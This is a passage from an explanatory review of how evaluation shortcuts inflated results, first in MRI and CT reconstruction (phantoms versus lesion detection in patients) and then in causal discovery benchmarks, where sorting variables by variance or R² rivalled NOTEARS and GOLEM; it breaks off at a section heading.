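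Finished images usually lack phase as well, so every pixel is a positive real number instead of a complex one. Each value in one half of k-space then determines the value at the opposite point in the other half, and about half the data are enough to recover the whole image.

These problems are similar to the inverse crime but easier to introduce by accident, because the images come from real patients and the processing happened inside a scanner or a database. Examples from two public databases showed signs of zero-padding. Even datasets that contain k-space may have similar problems. In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) study scans in which software had already filled in skipped k-space lines by comparing the signals from several coils. They derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that depends on which lines the scanner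 originally measured.

The experiments on processed data show that published scores can be inflated, but not how many are or whether any patient received a worse image as a result.

### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenges

The obvious remedy is to test on raw data. The fastMRI project, led by researchers at Facebook and New York University, has released large amounts of it since 2018. The project also ran competitions in which entrants reconstructed scans without access to the complete measurements. In 2019, the organisers used SSIM to choose finalists, and radiologists then ranked the finalists' knee images by overall quality (*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, 2020).

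*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) reports that many entries in 2019 did well at fourfold acceleration, but every entry began to miss signs of disease at eightfold. It also cites a study that found network reconstructions at fourfold acceleration were clinically interchangeable with ordinary ones. On this evidence, the limit on acceleration for networks of that period lay between fourfold and eightfold.

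For 2020 the organisers switched to brain scans and asked the radiologists to rank images by how well they showed disease, which is a better criterion than how good they looked. They held back the full data for 894 of 7,299 scans and received 19 submissions from eight groups. Six radiologists compared the finalists without knowing which team had produced which image. The team that came first on SSIM, the pixel score, also came first with the radiologists.

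SSIM was much less useful for judging whether an individual image was safe. Muckley and colleagues found *hallucinations*, false structures that the network had added, in images with high SSIM.

A smaller problem was that the reference images contained background noise, which SSIM counts as part of the truth, so a method could lose points by removing it. The organisers also chose cases with subtle disease for the fourfold contest and more obvious disease for the eightfold one, so the eightfold rankings are weak evidence of how well methods handle subtle lesions.

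A separate contest directly tested transfer between scanner manufacturers. Entrants trained only on the fastMRI data, which came from Siemens scanners, and then reconstructed scans from GE and Philips machines. Performance varied widely with the manufacturer. One difference was that the GE scanner automatically discarded some extra samples that the Siemens data included, which made the test harder even though the entrants had raw data this time.

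### Phantoms and their digital twins

Researchers may know what a phantom is made of without knowing what its image should look like. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse warms tissue, which expands slightly and emits sound. Detectors record the sound, and software calculates the initial pressure at each point. That pressure depends on how the light spread through the object as well as on the material, so researchers don't directly know the correct image even for a carefully made phantom.

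Gröhl, Kunyansky and colleagues (2025), in *Digital twins enable full-reference quality assessment of photoacoustic image reconstructions*, fill this gap with *digital twins*, simulations matched to particular phantoms and to the scanner itself. They used 30 cylindrical phantoms and measured how samples of each material absorb and scatter light. A simulation of the light then gave the pressure that each phantom should produce, and a simulation of the sound gave the signals that the detectors should record. With 15 of the phantoms, they calibrated the simulated signals against the real ones:

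$$g_{\text{real}} = a + (b\, g_{\text{sim}}) * h + c\, n,$$

where $h$ is the scanner's response to a very short pulse, the asterisk stands for convolution, $n$ is noise recorded in an empty water bath, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. They could then run each reconstruction method on real measurements and score its image against the simulated pressure. A fast method based on Fourier transforms performed about as well as a slower standard one.

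The main advantage of the twin over ordinary simulation is that anyone can check it by measuring the gap between simulated and recorded signals. One step is slightly circular, because the team drew the outlines of each phantom's parts by hand on images from delay-and-sum, the simplest of the methods they were comparing. Errors in those images could have carried over into the reference. A twin also doesn't make the phantom more like a patient. These phantoms were cylinders made of a few uniform materials, unlike a liver.

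### Dose savings in phantoms and missed lesions in patients

CT provides the clearest comparison between phantoms and patients, because overlapping teams at hospitals in Oslo tested the same GE software, TrueFidelity, on both. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2022) scanned a model of the upper abdomen with faint artificial lesions 4 to 8 mm wide. They showed twenty readers pairs of cropped images and asked which image contained lesions. They compared TrueFidelity with the older methods of filtered back projection, the standard technique for decades, and iterative reconstruction, which reduces noise without a trained network.

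The team fitted a curve to the percentage of correct answers against dose, rising from 50% (guessing) towards 100%. If the network at dose $d'$ matched an older method at dose $d$, the saving was $1 - d'/d$. For example, filtered back projection at 10 milligray (mGy), iterative reconstruction at 7.5 mGy and the network's strongest setting at 4.4 mGy performed equally well. The network's average dose saving was 55% compared with filtered back projection and 42% compared with iterative reconstruction.

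In the patient study, *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), 44 people with known liver metastases had a standard scan and two extra scans at lower doses. With a 42% saving, the network should have needed only about 8.2 mGy to match iterative reconstruction at the standard dose, which averaged 14.2 mGy. The medium-dose scan was close to that, averaging 7.8 mGy.

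Of 233 lesions no wider than 10 mm, two radiologists between them found 185 (79.4%) with iterative reconstruction at the standard dose, but only 128 (54.9%) with the network at the medium dose and 105 (45.1%) with the network at the low dose, which averaged 36% of the standard. For lesions over 10 mm, the decline was small and not statistically significant.

The network's images had 40% less noise than those from iterative reconstruction, and their *contrast-to-noise ratio*, the difference in brightness between liver and muscle divided by the noise, was 67% higher. Yet at equal dose this made almost no difference to detection. At the medium dose, the radiologists found 227 of the 348 lesions up to 20 mm with the network and 222 with iterative reconstruction. In the phantom, the network had raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 10 percentage points at comparable doses.

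Part of the loss at lower doses may be due to the study design rather than the reduced radiation. The extra scans were taken slightly later, when the contrast agent in the liver had begun to fade. The radiologist who decided which lesions were real also used the standard-dose scans, which may have biased the results in favour of those scans. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two reconstructions of the same scan, which did not show the advantage expected from the phantom tests.

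The most likely explanation is the difference in task. Readers in the phantom test chose between two small crops with a uniform background, knowing that one contained lesions. A radiologist has to search a whole liver, where blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat can hide a lesion or look like one. GE had also included phantom scans in the network's training data, which could have made the network perform unusually well on phantoms, though nobody has tested this.

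Iterative reconstruction, an older kind of software, had already shown a similar gap. According to the phantom paper's summary of earlier work, it kept faint lesions visible in phantoms at dose cuts of up to about 25%, but in patients it did not improve performance at moderate cuts, and detection got worse at larger ones. Phantom studies still suggest very low doses. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, from 2024, suggests that 0.5 mGy may be enough to find 1 cm lesions in the neck, but notes that smaller lesions and real patients remain untested.

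### Patient studies with different results

Radiologists can prefer images in which they miss more lesions. In Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, three radiologists read scans of 51 patients, reconstructed with filtered back projection at full dose and with a deep learning network at a 65% lower dose. They rated the low-dose images as better, and the metastases had a higher contrast-to-noise ratio in those images. But they found only 47 of the 65 lesions no wider than 5 mm at low dose, compared with 63 at full dose. This is weaker evidence against phantoms than the Oslo comparison, because the Oslo phantom study would not have supported a dose cut as large as 65%.

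Other software has performed well in patients. In 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues published *Image quality, diagnostic performance of reduced-dose abdominal CT*, a prospective study of 56 patients. Their algorithm combines a network with a physical model of the scanner and checks the image against the raw measurements. At half the dose, radiologists found 71.5% of lesions up to 10 mm, against 69.6% with conventional software at full dose and 62.4% with conventional software at half dose. Halving the dose therefore reduced detection with conventional software, and the algorithm made up for that loss. One of the team worked for the manufacturer, and the study did not determine why this algorithm succeeded where TrueFidelity had not.

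*Ultra-low-dose hepatic computed tomography*, by Hou, Feng and colleagues, is another prospective study from 2025 with a manufacturer's employee on the team. The researchers reduced the dose by 73% and described overall detection as comparable, with 133 of 147 lesions detected at low dose using the network and 144 at full dose. Twelve of the 14 lesions missed at low dose were smaller than 5 mm, and the drop in detection at that size was statistically significant. The network still did better than iterative reconstruction at the same low dose, detecting 42 of 54 small lesions compared with 31.

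| Patient study | Dose reduction | Lesion size | Found at standard dose | Found at reduced dose with a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Njølstad and colleagues | 46% | Up to 10 mm | 79.4% | 54.9% |
| Njølstad and colleagues | 64% | Up to 10 mm | 79.4% | 45.1% |
| Qiu and colleagues | About 50% | Up to 10 mm | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Jensen and colleagues | 65% | Up to 5 mm | 96.9% | 72.3% |
| Hou and colleagues | 73% | Under 5 mm | At least 94% | 77.8% |

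The percentages can't be compared between studies because the studies used different patients and different rules for counting a lesion as found. Dose cuts of 64% or more reduced detection of small lesions in every study that tested them, but the two studies that tested roughly half the dose had conflicting results.

Results at equal dose are mixed but slightly favour the networks. In *Low-dose liver CT*, Caruso, De Santis and colleagues (2023) compared TrueFidelity with iterative reconstruction. According to Njølstad and colleagues, TrueFidelity revealed 32 of 33 very small lesions, while iterative reconstruction revealed 26. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (2024), the network helped one of two readers find significantly more lesions. Njølstad and colleagues found no difference, and neither did another study they cite.

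Research from 2026 does not settle the matter, because much of it still measures how good the images look. Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography*, report image quality no worse than standard for scans of the lung arteries. *Improving visibility of small anatomical details*, also from 2026, infers possible dose savings from radiologists' ratings of a phantom and a dried human lung. Given Jensen and colleagues' result, such ratings cannot establish that a lower dose is safe for finding small lesions. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing* describes a prospective study of 80 patients that did concern liver metastases and suggested a dose saving of 45%. That study also switched to dual-energy CT, which scans with two X-ray energies, so the saving cannot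 be attributed to the network alone.

The evidence supports the claim that, with some deep-learning software, lowering the CT dose by about half or more caused radiologists to miss more small liver lesions, even when the images looked better. It does not show that deep-learning CT is worse than older software at the same dose. Radiologists also saw missed disease and invented anatomy in MRI reconstructions, but these were competition entries rather than images from routine care. The perturbation tests and the experiments on processed data establish faults in methods and in scores, but not an effect on diagnosis. None of the patient studies measured whether the missed lesions changed anyone's treatment or survival.

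## Causal discovery algorithms that won by reading the size of the variance

Causal discovery has few checks comparable to the phantoms and radiologists' readings used in imaging. In its usual simulations, effects nearly always had higher variance than their causes. Two influential algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM, scored very well on these data. In 2021, a method that did little more than sort the variables by variance scored about as well.

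### What observations can reveal about a causal graph

Most of these simulations use a *linear additive noise model*, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes (its *parents*) plus independent random noise:

$$X_j = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{parents}(j)} w_{kj} X_k + N_j.$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ is the strength of the arrow from $k$ to $j$, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow. The algorithm receives a table of observations and has to work out which weights are nonzero.

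Observational data often cannot determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The same is true of A ← B ← C and of A ← B → C. Graphs that imply the same independencies are *Markov equivalent*. If the noise is Gaussian and its variances can take any values, even unlimited data cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs.

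Extra assumptions can single out one causal graph among those that fit the data equally well. The LiNGAM method assumes non-Gaussian noise. Other methods assume that the noise has the same variance for every variable, an assumption that became central to the dispute over NOTEARS and GOLEM.

### NOTEARS and GOLEM

Ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs, far too many to check one by one. The older PC algorithm narrows the choice by testing for independencies, while greedy equivalence search changes the graph one arrow at a time to improve a score. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, proposed adjusting all the weights at once, much as one trains a neural network. Their algorithm, NOTEARS, solves

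$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{2n}\|X - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(W) = 0,$$

where $X$ is the table of $n$ observations and $W$ the matrix of weights. The first term is the squared error that remains after predicting every variable from its parents, and the second discourages unnecessary arrows. The new idea was $h$, a smooth function that equals zero exactly when the graph has no cycles:

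$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big) - d.$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, and $W \circ W$ squares each weight so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel. The diagonal of the $k$th power of this matrix is nonzero only if some route of $k$ arrows returns to its starting point. The exponential combines all the powers, and the trace sums the diagonal. For two variables with weight $a$ from A to B and weight $b$ from B to A, the formula gives $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. The program starts with no arrows, raises the penalty on $h$ in stages until the cycles are gone, and then deletes weights below a threshold, usually 0.3.

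Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on random graphs with 10 to 100 variables, using Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs, which connect pairs of variables at random, and scale-free (SF) graphs, which have a few hubs with many connections. The number in a label such as ER-2 is the average number of arrows per variable. Greedy equivalence search was competitive on sparse graphs but much less accurate on denser ones. PC and LiNGAM were so much less accurate that Zheng and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. NOTEARS did well with Gaussian, exponential and Gumbel noise, without using information about the noise type.

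GOLEM came two years later. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, replaced the squared error with a Gaussian likelihood and the strict ban on cycles with a penalty. If $r_j$ is the sum of squared errors in predicting variable $j$, the main terms of the two versions are

$$\text{GOLEM-EV: } \frac{d}{2}\log\sum_j r_j, \qquad \text{GOLEM-NV: } \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log r_j.$$

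GOLEM-EV assumes equal noise variances, and GOLEM-NV allows unequal ones. Because GOLEM-NV tended to get stuck in poor solutions, Ng and colleagues started it from GOLEM-EV's answer. In the main simulations, gradient-based methods consistently beat the older ones, and GOLEM-EV handled 3,200 variables in 12.4 hours. Both versions did well with exponential and Gumbel noise, which they called surprising because the likelihood assumes Gaussian noise.

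### Two ways to count errors

The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the number of pairs of variables whose connection is wrong. A missing, extra or reversed arrow counts as one error.

The *structural intervention distance* (SID) measures how useful an estimated graph is for predicting the effects of interventions. For each ordered pair $(i, j)$, one computes the effect on $j$ of setting $i$ to a chosen value, adjusting for $i$'s parents in the estimated graph. SID is the number of pairs for which this procedure can give a wrong answer, so it ranges from 0 to $d(d-1)$.

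*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) gives an example in which SHD and SID differ widely. X₁ causes X₂, and both cause three further variables. Adding a false arrow between two of those three gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 0, because adjusting for an unnecessary parent does no harm here. Reversing the arrow between X₁ and X₂ also gives an SHD of 1, but an SID of 8. In general, extra arrows do not increase SID if the graph contains all the true ones. A graph with every possible arrow therefore has an SID of 0 if the variables are in a correct causal order, so SID mainly tests the order.

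### Why variance grows along the arrows

The model's equation gives the variance of a variable in terms of its parents:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_j) = \sum_k w_{kj}^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_k) + 2\sum_{k<l} w_{kj}w_{lj}\operatorname{Cov}(X_k, X_l) + \operatorname{Var}(N_j).$$

Simulations usually draw each weight independently and uniformly from the ranges −2 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 2. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the covariance terms average to zero, and the average of $w^2$ is 1.75. So on average, a variable's variance is 1.75 times the sum of its parents' variances, plus the variance of its own noise.

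For example, suppose that both weights in the chain A → B → C are 1.5 and every noise term has variance 1. The variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(B) = 1.5^2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.25, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(C) = 1.5^2 \times 3.25 + 1 \approx 8.31.$$

Anyone who sorts the three columns by variance has the causal order.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, introduced *varsortability* to measure how well this works. It is the share of directed paths that start at a variable with lower variance than the one they end at:

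$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,\,j,\,k)\,\in\,P} s_{ij}.$$

Here $P$ lists every case in which a path of $k$ arrows leads from $i$ to $j$, and $|P|$ is the number of cases. The score $s_{ij}$ is 1 if $X_i$ has the smaller variance, ½ if the two variances are equal, and 0 otherwise. The chain has three such paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and the variance rises along all of them, so $v = 1$. Recording A in a unit ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and raises its variance to 100. The variance now rises only along the path from B to C, so $v$ falls to ⅓, although the causal relationships are the same.

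Reisach and colleagues also calculated the probability that variance rises along a single arrow A → B in the usual simulations, assuming that the two variables have no common ancestor and no other path connects them. The variance of B is then at least $w^2\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(N_B)$, so it exceeds that of A whenever the weight $w$ is above 1 or below −1. Two thirds of the weights meet this condition, so the probability is at least ⅔. If A has no parents, its variance comes only from its own noise. With noise standard deviations drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, the probability then exceeds 0.93.

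These are lower bounds, and varsortability was higher in the simulated graphs. In graphs with 50 variables, it averaged 0.97 for ER-1, 0.99 for ER-2 and nearly 1 for SF-4.

### Sorting by variance as a baseline

To find out how much of a high score the variances could explain, Reisach and colleagues built a trivial baseline called *sortnregress*. It has two steps:

1. Sort the variables by increasing variance.
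2. Regress each variable on all those before it, using a method (the Lasso) that sets weak coefficients to zero, and draw an arrow for each coefficient that remains.

The experiments followed the designs of the NOTEARS and GOLEM papers. The main ones used ER-2, SF-2 and SF-4 graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables, 1,000 observations per graph and ten repetitions. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel. In one Gaussian condition, every noise term had a standard deviation of 1, while in the other conditions the standard deviations varied between 0.5 and 2. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in every setting.

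The team ran each algorithm on the raw data and again after *standardising* the data (shifting and rescaling every variable to mean 0 and variance 1). Standardising leaves the causal graph unchanged but makes all the variances equal, so varsortability becomes exactly ½.

On raw data, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did extremely well, and sortnregress matched them. On standardised data, both algorithms did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than the same regressions with the variables in a random order. The pattern was similar for all the noise and graph types and a wide range of thresholds for deleting weak arrows.

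A simple greedy search that adds whichever arrow most reduces the squared error also went from excellent to poor after standardisation, so the problem was not specific to continuous optimisation. Standardising may have made the exact graph impossible to recover, since equivalent Gaussian graphs cannot be told apart without further assumptions. For graphs with 10 variables, Reisach and colleagues therefore checked whether the algorithms at least found the right group of equivalent graphs. NOTEARS and GOLEM failed at this too on standardised data, although the group can in principle be identified from such data.

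GOLEM-NV, by contrast, did better on standardised data. In these experiments it started from an empty graph, although its developers recommend starting from GOLEM-EV's answer. The recommended start did not help on standardised data.

The baseline's success depended on varsortability. In a separate test with 10-variable graphs, sortnregress beat a random order when varsortability was above 0.66, performed about the same as random between 0.33 and 0.66, with no significant difference, and did worse than random below 0.33. To get enough graphs with low varsortability, the researchers had to shrink the weights to absolute values between 0.1 and 0.5 and still discard many graphs whose varsortability was too high. Varsortability was 0.57 on the one real dataset they tried, a set of protein measurements.

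Nonlinear simulations had the same weakness. Reisach and colleagues simulated data with smooth random functions in place of linear effects and tested an even cruder baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and draws an arrow from each one to every variable after it. They compared this with the same procedure using a random order.

| Graph type | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
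|---|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| ER-4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| SF-1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| SF-4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Both procedures draw every possible arrow, so the difference in SID comes entirely from how they order the variables. On ER-1 graphs, sorting by variance removed almost three quarters of the errors without modeling how the variables affect one another. Some published algorithms had improved on random graphs by similar amounts, though on data from a somewhat different generator. Other nonlinear simulations were less extreme, with average varsortability as low as 0.71.

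### Why squared error depends on the scale

Two variables are enough to show how the scale determines the answer. A variable without parents contributes its whole variance to the squared error, while a variable with a parent contributes only the variance that the parent cannot predict. The table applies this to A and B from the chain.

| Data | Total error for A → B | Total error for B → A |
|---|---|---|
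| Original scale | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56 |
| Standardised | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 |
| A in a unit ten times smaller | 100 + 1 = 101 | 3.25 + 30.77 = 34.02 |

On the original scale, the correct direction has the smaller error. Standardising makes the two errors equal, and changing the unit of A gives the wrong direction the smaller error. Reisach and colleagues prove that, with two variables, the arrow with the smaller squared error always points from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance.

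For larger graphs they argue from *gradients*, which the program uses to change each weight so as to reduce the error. At the start, when all weights are zero, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to $X^\top X$. This matrix is symmetric, so the first step changes the weights for $i \to j$ and $j \to i$ by the same amount. If the step is small, the variables with the highest variance still have the largest errors afterwards. Arrows pointing into those variables can reduce the total error most, so the weights of those arrows tend to grow faster. Once the penalty on cycles forces the program to drop one arrow of each opposing pair, dropping the one that points into the variable with lower variance usually loses less accuracy. In data with high varsortability, that is usually the wrong arrow.

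GOLEM-NV divides the gradient for each variable by that variable's current error. This reverses the initial advantage, favouring arrows into low-variance variables. That fits GOLEM-NV's poor results on raw data and its improvement after standardising.

The argument depends on the first few steps largely fixing the structure, which Reisach and colleagues call a conjecture. It also fits GOLEM better than NOTEARS, because GOLEM takes small steps, whereas NOTEARS takes a large first step that can change which variables have the largest errors. The effect of standardising is an experimental result, so it holds even if this explanation is wrong.

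Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, independently found the same problem soon after the first version of Reisach and colleagues' paper appeared. They simulated four variables with uniform noise and set the sparsity penalty to zero so that it could not cause dependence on scale. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow on the standardised data. LiNGAM found the correct graph both times. They then multiplied one variable by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. As that variable's variance grew, NOTEARS changed it from a cause of other variables into an effect of them. In their runs, too, the first round of optimisation largely determined the final structure.

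Kaiser and Sipos conclude that methods of this kind are unsuitable for finding true causes in real data. Their example doesn't fully support this, because it shows that the answer depends on the scale of the data but not that the scale is always wrong.

### An earlier warning from a climate competition

The Causality 4 Climate competition at the 2019 NeurIPS machine learning conference had already produced evidence that scale mattered. Entrants had to find causal links in time series that imitated weather and climate data. *Causal structure learning from time series* (Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry, four simple algorithms that came first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in 13 others. The algorithms regress present values on past ones and treat a large coefficient as evidence of a causal link.

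Statisticians normally divide each coefficient by its standard error to see whether it could be due to chance. When the team did this, or normalised the data first, accuracy dropped considerably. To find out why, they simulated 100 random linear models with 50 variables and equal noise variances, and scored possible arrows by the raw coefficient and by this ratio. The raw coefficients did better. After the team rescaled the models to give every variable the same variance, the two scores did about equally well. When they made variance fall along the causal order, the ratio did better.

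Weichwald and colleagues did not regard this as a fault in the competition. They suggested that raw coefficients may be preferable when the data have a natural common scale, such as air pressure measured in the same unit at several places, but that normalising is still a reasonable first step when nobody knows the right scale. Sebastian Weichwald later co-wrote the varsortability paper, which reinterprets the competition's results as dominated by information in the scale of the data.

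### When the scale is legitimate evidence

Sorting by variance can be a sound method. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains the reasoning behind a 2014 proof by Peters and Bühlmann. If every noise term has variance $\sigma^2$, a root has variance $\sigma^2$ and every other variable has more, so the variable with the lowest variance must be a root. One can then remove its contribution from the remaining variables and repeat the argument. In the chain, A has the lowest variance. Without A's contribution, B has variance 1 and C has 3.25, so B comes next. This procedure identifies the whole graph even with Gaussian noise. *On Causal Discovery with Equal Variance Assumption* (Chen, Drton and Wang, 2018) turned the idea into a fast algorithm before anyone defined varsortability.

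*Identifying Total Causal Effects in Linear Models under Partial Homoscedasticity* (2024) defends the assumption of equal noise for exploratory work on variables from similar domains or measurements from similar machines. The assumption might be reasonable for a network of identical pressure sensors, but not for a table containing age, income and blood pressure, because changing from dollars to yuan would change the variance of income. A shared unit doesn't guarantee equal noise either. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances can be in centimetres, but the effect may still vary less than the cause.

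Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) wrote the most detailed reply, *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*; Ng and Zhang had also developed GOLEM. They dispute that these algorithms succeed because of high varsortability, and give a counterexample with three variables. P causes Q with weight 0.5, Q causes R with weight 0.5, and P also causes R with weight 1. The noise variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The variances of P, Q and R are then 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, so varsortability is 1 and sortnregress would put the variables in the right order. But the true graph has a total squared error of 2, and reversing the arrow between Q and R lowers it to about 1.92. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million observations. Ng and colleagues also prove that the true graph can have the lowest squared error even when varsortability is low.

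Their alternative explanation is that standardising breaks the assumption of equal noise variances. Dividing a variable by its standard deviation also shrinks its noise, especially for variables far down the causal order. In the chain, standardising changes the noise variances from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.31 and 0.12. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and an average of four connections each, the largest noise variance after standardising was about 2,079 times the smallest. Least squares has a theoretical guarantee only when this ratio is close to 1. When Ng and colleagues increased the ratio directly, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and two non-gradient methods based on squared error all performed worse.

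The counterexample shows that NOTEARS does more than sort by variance, and that high varsortability does not guarantee success. But it leaves open what produced the high scores on the standard benchmarks, where the weights and noise follow particular distributions and sorting by variance was enough to match those scores. Under either explanation, these algorithms need data on a scale where the noise variances are roughly comparable. The simulations always provided such a scale, but someone with real data may be unable to tell whether their data are on one.

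The two camps agree that GOLEM-NV does badly on raw data when it starts from an empty graph. Ng and colleagues ran it this way on data with varsortability of 0.97, and its average SHD was 120, whereas a graph with no arrows would have scored 50. The older PC algorithm scored 1.6, after both answers were converted to groups of equivalent graphs. The gradient argument also implies that GOLEM-NV will do badly in this setting. Ng and colleagues blame the many poor solutions in which the optimisation can get stuck, and found that GOLEM-NV did well when it started from the answer of a greedy search. This suggests that its strong results in 2020 came largely from starting at GOLEM-EV's solution.

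Ng and colleagues also identified another benchmark artifact, the threshold of 0.3 for deleting weak arrows. The simulated weights were never between −0.5 and 0.5, so this threshold could remove many false arrows with little risk to true ones. A user with real data would not know whether the weights had such a gap, or where. When Ng and colleagues simulated smaller weights with a million observations, the same threshold deleted true arrows and made the results worse. They concede that earlier comparisons with older algorithms may therefore not have been completely fair.

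One possible remedy is a score that does not depend on the scale of the data. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) acknowledges that many of these algorithms exploit rising variance, and proves that with a suitable likelihood score the best possible solution is the same in any units. In practice, an algorithm may not find that solution, as GOLEM-NV's difficulties illustrate. Scale also complicates comparisons between algorithms. *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (2024) varied several features of simulated data and found that scale interacted with the largest number of other features.

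### The pattern that remains after standardising

Reisach and colleagues found that simulated datasets contain another clue to causal order, which remains even after standardising. As variance accumulates along a chain, each variable's own noise becomes a smaller part of its total variance, so neighbouring variables become more strongly correlated. In the chain A → B → C, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C. Standardising doesn't change correlations, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.94 still indicates that the chain runs towards C.

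They used this to decide which way a chain runs, by choosing the direction in which the correlations tend to increase. A chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent, so guessing would be right half the time. On standardised data with the usual weights, the rule was right 73% of the time for chains of three variables and 97% for chains of ten. Limiting the weights to between 0.5 and 0.9 in absolute value reduced accuracy on ten-variable chains to 71%.

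Rescaling by adjusting the weights during the simulation also left a detectable pattern. It reduced the rule's accuracy to 69% for ten variables with the usual weights, but sorting by variance still gave the right direction 79% of the time. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) later extended the search for such patterns from chains to general graphs, using a measure called R²-sortability that does not depend on the variables' units.

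## Repaired simulators and real-data tests in causal discovery

After the discovery of varsortability, many researchers began to standardise their simulated data before testing algorithms on them, but standardising doesn't change the pattern in the correlations. Other researchers have since redesigned the simulators or turned to real measurements. NOTEARS lost its lead on the redesigned simulators, and the best method on one large synthetic benchmark did poorly on real tables. Researchers can't yet use real data to determine which simulator is the most realistic, because hardly any real system has a causal graph that is known with certainty.

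### Sorting by R²

In the chain A → B → C with weights of 1.5 and unit noise, the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.83 to 0.94. The share of a variable's variance that comes from its causes also rises, from 0 for A to 0.69 for B and 0.88 for C. Changing the units does not alter these shares.

Nobody can compute the shares without already knowing the causes. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, by a team that included all three discoverers of varsortability, therefore uses a substitute that requires no causal knowledge. It predicts each variable from all the others by linear regression and takes the coefficient of determination,

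$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_j - \hat{X}_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)},$$

where $\hat{X}_j$ is the prediction. A variable's causes are among the predictors, so $R^2$ is at least as high as the share they explain. It is often higher, because a variable's effects also help to predict it.

*R²-sortability* is the share of directed paths along which $R^2$ rises. It is varsortability with $R^2$ in place of the variance. At 1, sorting the variables by $R^2$ gives the causal order, at 0 it gives the reverse order, and at 0.5 it is no better than guessing.

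The three-variable chain is not perfectly R²-sortable. Its values of $R^2$ are 0.69 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.88 for C. B has the highest because it can be predicted from neighbours on both sides. $R^2$ rises from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so R²-sortability is ⅔ and sorting by $R^2$ gives the order A, C, B. The problem shrinks in longer chains. With ten such variables, only the last two are out of order, and R²-sortability is 44/45, or 0.98.

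To see how much an algorithm could gain from this pattern, the team built another trivial baseline, *R²-SortnRegress*, which works like sortnregress but sorts the variables by $R^2$. They tested it on standardised data from 1,000 simulated models with 20 variables and 40 arrows each. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the baseline beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was close to 1, it beat the PC algorithm and matched or beat a fast version of greedy equivalence search. On scale-free graphs, which were more R²-sortable, it beat both established methods except at the lowest R²-sortability values. The baseline achieved these results even though the scoring favoured the established methods by filling in the correct direction for any arrow they left undirected.

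High values are common. R²-sortability averaged about 0.8 in most of the settings the team tried with the usual weights.

The weights are the main reason. The team proved that if the average of $\log|w|$ is above zero, the variance grows without limit along a chain and $R^2$ approaches 1. That average is about 0.16 for weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. In a chain with weights of 1.5, the tenth variable's own noise makes up 0.04% of its variance, so after standardising, it is nearly an exact copy of the ninth. A benchmark meant to test algorithms on noisy systems therefore tests them partly on almost deterministic ones.

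Smaller edge weights only partly fix R²-sortability. Weights between 0.1 and 0.5 lowered it on Erdős–Rényi graphs, but it generally stayed above 0.5 on scale-free graphs. Effects this weak also shrink along a path, which makes distant variables hard to connect.

### Standardising each variable as it is made

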